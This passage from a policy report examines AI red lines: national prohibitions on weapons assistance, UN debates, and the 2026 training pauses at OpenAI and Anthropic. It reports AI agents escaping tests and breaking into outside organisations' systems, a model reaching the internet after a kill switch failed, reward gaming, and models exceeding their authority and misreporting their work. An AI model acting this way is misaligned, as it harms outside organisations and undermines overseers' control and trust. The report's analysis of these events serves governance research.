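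None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability level at which it takes effect, so even the single rule on CBRN weapons lacks a measurable trigger for when a developer should stop. More than half of the prohibitions, including 27 of the 39 absolute bans, do not specify how a breach would be detected.

### How far to trust the count

The researchers had connections to the campaign. One of the five works for The Future Society, and the paper thanks the call's two lead organisers for their help. Any bias from these ties would more likely have led the researchers to find support for the campaign's domains than to overlook it. They also checked every document for provisions on CBRN uplift and loss of control before asking whether it concerned general-purpose AI, so that a weapons clause in a broader AI law would still count.

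But the rules of inclusion left out most ordinary weapons law. A law that does not mention general-purpose AI counted only if it identified a harm specific to such AI and expressly covered AI-generated material or conduct. Suppose a country has a statute under the Chemical Weapons Convention that imprisons anyone who makes a nerve agent or helps someone else make one. A person who made the agent with a chatbot's help would be guilty, but the statute would not count. The figure of one therefore covers only prohibitions written with AI in mind, and the other nineteen jurisdictions may still prohibit AI-assisted weapons work under ordinary law.

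Schwab and colleagues also excluded defence and national security. AI laws often exempt these fields, and governments may not publish the rules that apply there, so the researchers could not have known whether a rule was missing or just unpublished. The exclusion probably affects weapons more than any other civilian danger on the lists, since a government that restricted exports of models with biological capabilities might well do so under a security law.

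Other limits matter less here. The researchers generally made one record for each section of a document, so the totals partly reflect how legislators divide their texts. They chose the jurisdictions for variety, not as a representative sample. They also used an AI model to find and code many of the provisions, though a person checked each record against the original.

The study's figures on risk assessment suggest that governments are aware of the danger. Eleven provisions on assessing systemic risk name CBRN weapons, and the same number name loss of control. Most of the CBRN provisions come from the EU or assign the assessment to a public authority. Governments outside the United States and China have been more willing to ask for studies of AI help with these weapons than to forbid such help.

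### Why the weapons treaties did not produce AI prohibitions

Schwab and colleagues conclude that prohibitions are most common where domestic law "already provided a vehicle", such as criminal law or online safety regulation, and least common where it did not. For example, the law already banned child sexual abuse material, and police and regulators already enforced the ban, so legislators could cover the AI version with an amendment.

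Weapons assistance seems to contradict this. The two conventions and Resolution 1540 require governments to outlaw private weapons work, so nearly every jurisdiction in the study should have had a criminal law to amend. If an existing law were enough, weapons assistance should be one of the most common items in national AI rules.

One reason may be that existing weapons laws already cover an attacker who uses AI. The conventions define weapons by purpose, so a pathogen made with AI is as illegal as one made without it. Older laws on abuse images, by contrast, did not always clearly cover a synthetic picture of a child who does not exist. Legislators have more reason to write a rule that mentions AI when existing law leaves a gap like this. The same explanation fits cyberattacks. Most countries already outlaw breaking into computers, whatever the tool, and the study found no AI-specific prohibition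 on offensive cyber capability.

The existing laws are much weaker against a developer that does not know what its users are doing. An amendment would not be enough to fix this, because the legislature would have to decide how much help a model may give and appoint someone to test it. It would also need power over the developer, and none of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a frontier developer. A government can at least regulate the platforms that carry abuse images or election deepfakes, but help with a weapon may pass directly from a foreign company's model to a user whom the criminal law already covers, leaving no local business to regulate.

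Existing regulators seem to matter as much as existing law. A quarter of the documents in the study govern a single sector. Together they cover nine sectors, including financial services, elections, health and online services, but not chemicals or biosecurity. Financial supervisors could issue AI guidance to banks they already oversaw, whereas the national authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention are used to dealing with chemical plants and traders. An existing law therefore works best as a basis for AI rules when a regulator already supervises the right companies.

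Legislators may also respond mainly to harms that have already occurred. The Future Society notes that reports of AI-generated child abuse material rose sharply in 2025, while nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with AI. This would help explain why many warnings but few rules cover weapons. The explanation fits cyberattacks less well, because they had caused plenty of damage before AI agents could carry them out.

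The best explanation probably combines the first two. Existing law covers the attacker well enough that an AI-specific ban looks unnecessary, and these governments have little power over the developer. The American experience supports this, since California, home to several of the largest developers, names weapons in its law on them, although the law does not impose a ban.

Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, who argues that countries without a frontier developer achieve more by governing how people deploy AI than by trying to constrain its development. On that view, the governments' 90 prohibitions on use are a sensible choice. But others then have to deal with the capability itself, and for weapons assistance that means mainly the EU, the United States, China and the companies developing AI.

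### Red lines at the United Nations

The campaign hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but the summit's declaration set no thresholds. The next opportunity was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the organisers wanted an outcome document summarising clear and verifiable red lines. According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, it took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July under a General Assembly resolution, and its sessions covered four themes, including the social and technical implications of AI and unequal access to it.

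More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings, reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Guterres thereby backed the campaign's central term, but this did not settle what the lines should be.

Much of the discussion around the dialogue linked red lines to human rights. Three days before it opened, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) called for bans on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* lists, under the heading of human agency and dignity, a session on putting red lines into practice run by two civil society coalitions and the UN human rights office. This emphasis is unsurprising from human rights organisations.

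Official accounts had a similar emphasis. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* stressed children's safety and the protection of rights in policing, health care and justice. It quoted Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the dialogue, warning that AI in the wrong hands could be used for coercion and propaganda and to damage democratic institutions. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* listed unequal access to AI, human rights, children and international cooperation among the recurring themes.

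These concerns resemble those that already dominate national prohibitions. Most of the delegations came from countries that buy or use advanced models without building them, and that see the domestic effects on elections, policing and children. Weapons specialists also had a separate forum, the Biological Weapons Convention's working group, which met in the same city a month later. The weapons treaties may therefore have made weapons less prominent in general negotiations on AI, because diplomats could regard the subject as someone else's work.

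For the end of 2026, the campaign proposed either a General Assembly resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments to begin negotiating a treaty. The second route could begin without the United States or China, as the landmine treaty did. That might work for surveillance or child protection, which each country can regulate at home. It would do less about AI assistance with weapons, because most of the developers are in those two countries.

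## What triggered the training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, the month of the Geneva dialogue, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, safety tests and a planned release. Neither company cited help with biological or chemical weapons as a reason for any of these halts in its published explanations. The table also includes three earlier interruptions at Anthropic.

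| Company | What stopped | When | Finding or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three days of training on Mythos Preview, which the company undid | February | The model was gaming its rewards |
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | April; a derived model with more restrictions followed in June | Skill at finding software flaws |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Tasks that rewarded cheating, and faults in the training software |
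| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July breach | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The breach, and Astra's possible hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | From 7 August | Astra's possible hacking ability |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Mostly resumed by 31 August | Models had entered real organisations' systems |
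| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Confirmed on 28 September | The model exceeded its authority and reported its work poorly |

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nobody had told them to attack anyone.

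OpenAI first stopped its strongest models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that the largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted ten days later, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

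OpenAI had also become worried about Astra, a model that had no part in the breach. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

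On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in any category. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The designation slowed Astra for weeks, but OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

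OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ slightly. The August announcement cites both the breach and the evidence about Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". "Path to Astra" says the pause followed the breach and was meant to harden the training systems.

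The timing suggests that the accidental breach started the pause and that the capability threshold probably extended it. By 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra a week later.

An existing trigger may also have required OpenAI to pause sooner. In July, several safety experts told Fortune that the models behind the breach might already belong in a risk category that required a pause under OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was only at the High level, which requires safeguards. If the experts were right, the company's tests had missed a dangerous ability, and outsiders learned of it when the models used it.

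### Anthropic's halts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing transcripts of its own past evaluations on 23 July. A week later it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own testing.

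Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told it was offline, and their usual cyber safeguards were switched off so that evaluators could measure their full ability. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the models themselves, which tended to reason away inconvenient evidence and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

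The company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal evaluations. For several weeks it also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring software.

Anthropic had interrupted its work twice earlier in the year because models were learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned task. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use. The freeze did not halt training itself.

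To learn whether such faults could lead to the behaviour seen that summer, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It would also give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy an automated grader. This is the only mention of biological weapons in Anthropic's account of its pauses, and it concerns a model misbehaving in an experiment, not a terrorist asking for help. Still, the finding shows that weapons assistance and loss of control can overlap, because a model that puts a high score above everything else may ignore the limits meant to prevent misuse.

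### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to have none. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both on 1 October.

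During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The company had kept a few outside connections for purposes like logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without live internet access for now. It had paused training in September in response to one incident, but its wider review revealed a much larger problem. By late October, the review had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

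OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She also criticised how it reported its work to users. Both complaints concern the model's behaviour on ordinary assignments rather than what it could teach an attacker.

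OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The model is also the first OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. According to the card, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Jain had found a similar fault in GPT-6.1, so OpenAI evidently treats such faults as a matter of degree.

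In November OpenAI described a more general rule, under which a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. The reviewers consider the model's abilities together with its alignment and the protections around it. A model could fail a review because of any danger, including weapons assistance, but the company introduced the process because of the events since July.

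### Whether any halt concerned weapons

In "Path to Astra", OpenAI says its safeguards must cover two dangers: malicious people using the model for cyberattacks, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. Biology appears in the company's August announcements only as a precedent. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts, but did not announce a pause in training.

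One government restriction is harder to classify. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the department cited "undefined national security concerns". Fortune (2026) reports that the models were unavailable to everyone for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Weapons may have been among the officials' concerns, but hacking seems more likely, because the earlier Mythos Preview's abilities had alarmed banks and security agencies that spring. The order limited access to finished models and did not stop training.

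### Why weapons assistance stopped nothing

The companies' rules partly explain the record. The weapons thresholds that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached called for safeguards rather than a halt, and OpenAI's models have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity but not in biology. GPT-6.2 made slight overall progress on tests related to the Critical biological threshold, and Thezvi doubted that it belonged at that level but was not sure. No model had clearly reached that level when GPT-6.2 was released, and the first to do so would be the first real test of a weapons trigger.

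A written threshold slowed Astra, but no published capability threshold required Anthropic's pauses, OpenAI's September pause or the decision on GPT-6.1. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. Most of the year's halts resulted from actions models had taken without permission, whereas the existing framework mainly covers what models are capable of.

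A more reassuring explanation is that filters against weapons assistance worked well enough that no halt was needed. The absence of any known AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence for this, since few people may have tried and the filters had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are presumably easier to identify than the general public, which limits the danger, and the models could still refuse requests.

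*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, notes that Anthropic revised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap in its safeguards, but kept it no higher than "low". The pauses Anthropic described two weeks later had other causes. This is good evidence that a failed safeguard against weapons assistance did not trigger a halt, even at the company whose first threshold concerns such weapons.

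The better explanation for most of the halts is that hacking by AI agents had caused incidents, while help with weapons was still only a predicted danger. Companies' testing methods widen this difference. To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators give it a computer and a target, so a mistake in the setup can harm a real organisation even if everyone involved means well. When they test a chat model's knowledge of pathogens, they receive only text, so the test itself ordinarily can't cause an accident.

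Astra is the main exception. OpenAI slowed it because of test results and expert judgement, before it had attacked anyone. A forecast can evidently trigger a slowdown when the tests are convincing and a written rule attaches a consequence to their results. Tests for the highest biological thresholds cannot be as direct.

Relying on incidents also has a weakness, because they can go unnoticed. Anthropic's models had entered an outside system in April, but no work stopped until the company looked in July, after a rival's disclosure. A person who got help with a pathogen might leave only an ordinary-looking conversation, and the first visible incident could be an outbreak. The events of 2026 show what interrupted work at two companies, but they are a poor measure of which dangers are greatest.

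### Proposals since July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter made a single request, that the US support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask for an immediate pause.

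The open letter's main concern was that companies might soon automate AI research. The full text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns of progress that "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The breach cannot fully explain the emphasis on automation, because the letter is about the speed of research, not hacking. In June, before the incidents became public, Anthropic had published a long report on AI systems that help build their successors.

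Members of Congress responded more directly to the breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued in an interview republished by his office that the bill should pass that year because advanced models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". A shutdown power would also help against a model that was giving weapons advice, but Lieu made his case without that example.

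In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that misuse of biology should come first among the nearer dangers, but in June 2026 he put cyber risks first, writing that they had arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. This later order ranks the dangers by when they would arrive, and he may still consider a pandemic worse than a cyberattack. His September call to pace frontier AI development asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies and for common safety standards among developers and governments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Evaluators could use both measures for weapons as easily as for automated research.

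Biological weapons remained part of the debate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, named cyber offence first and biological misuse second, ahead of autonomy and alignment. That summer, Anthropic warned of "cyberattacks or biological attacks" in a statement quoted by Willison. But both texts put hacking first, as did the White House accord in September.

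The change is clearest among state legislators. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on developers to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing their work. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), warns of a catastrophe if companies build highly capable systems "before solving problems of alignment and safety". New York's law, by contrast, lists weapons first.
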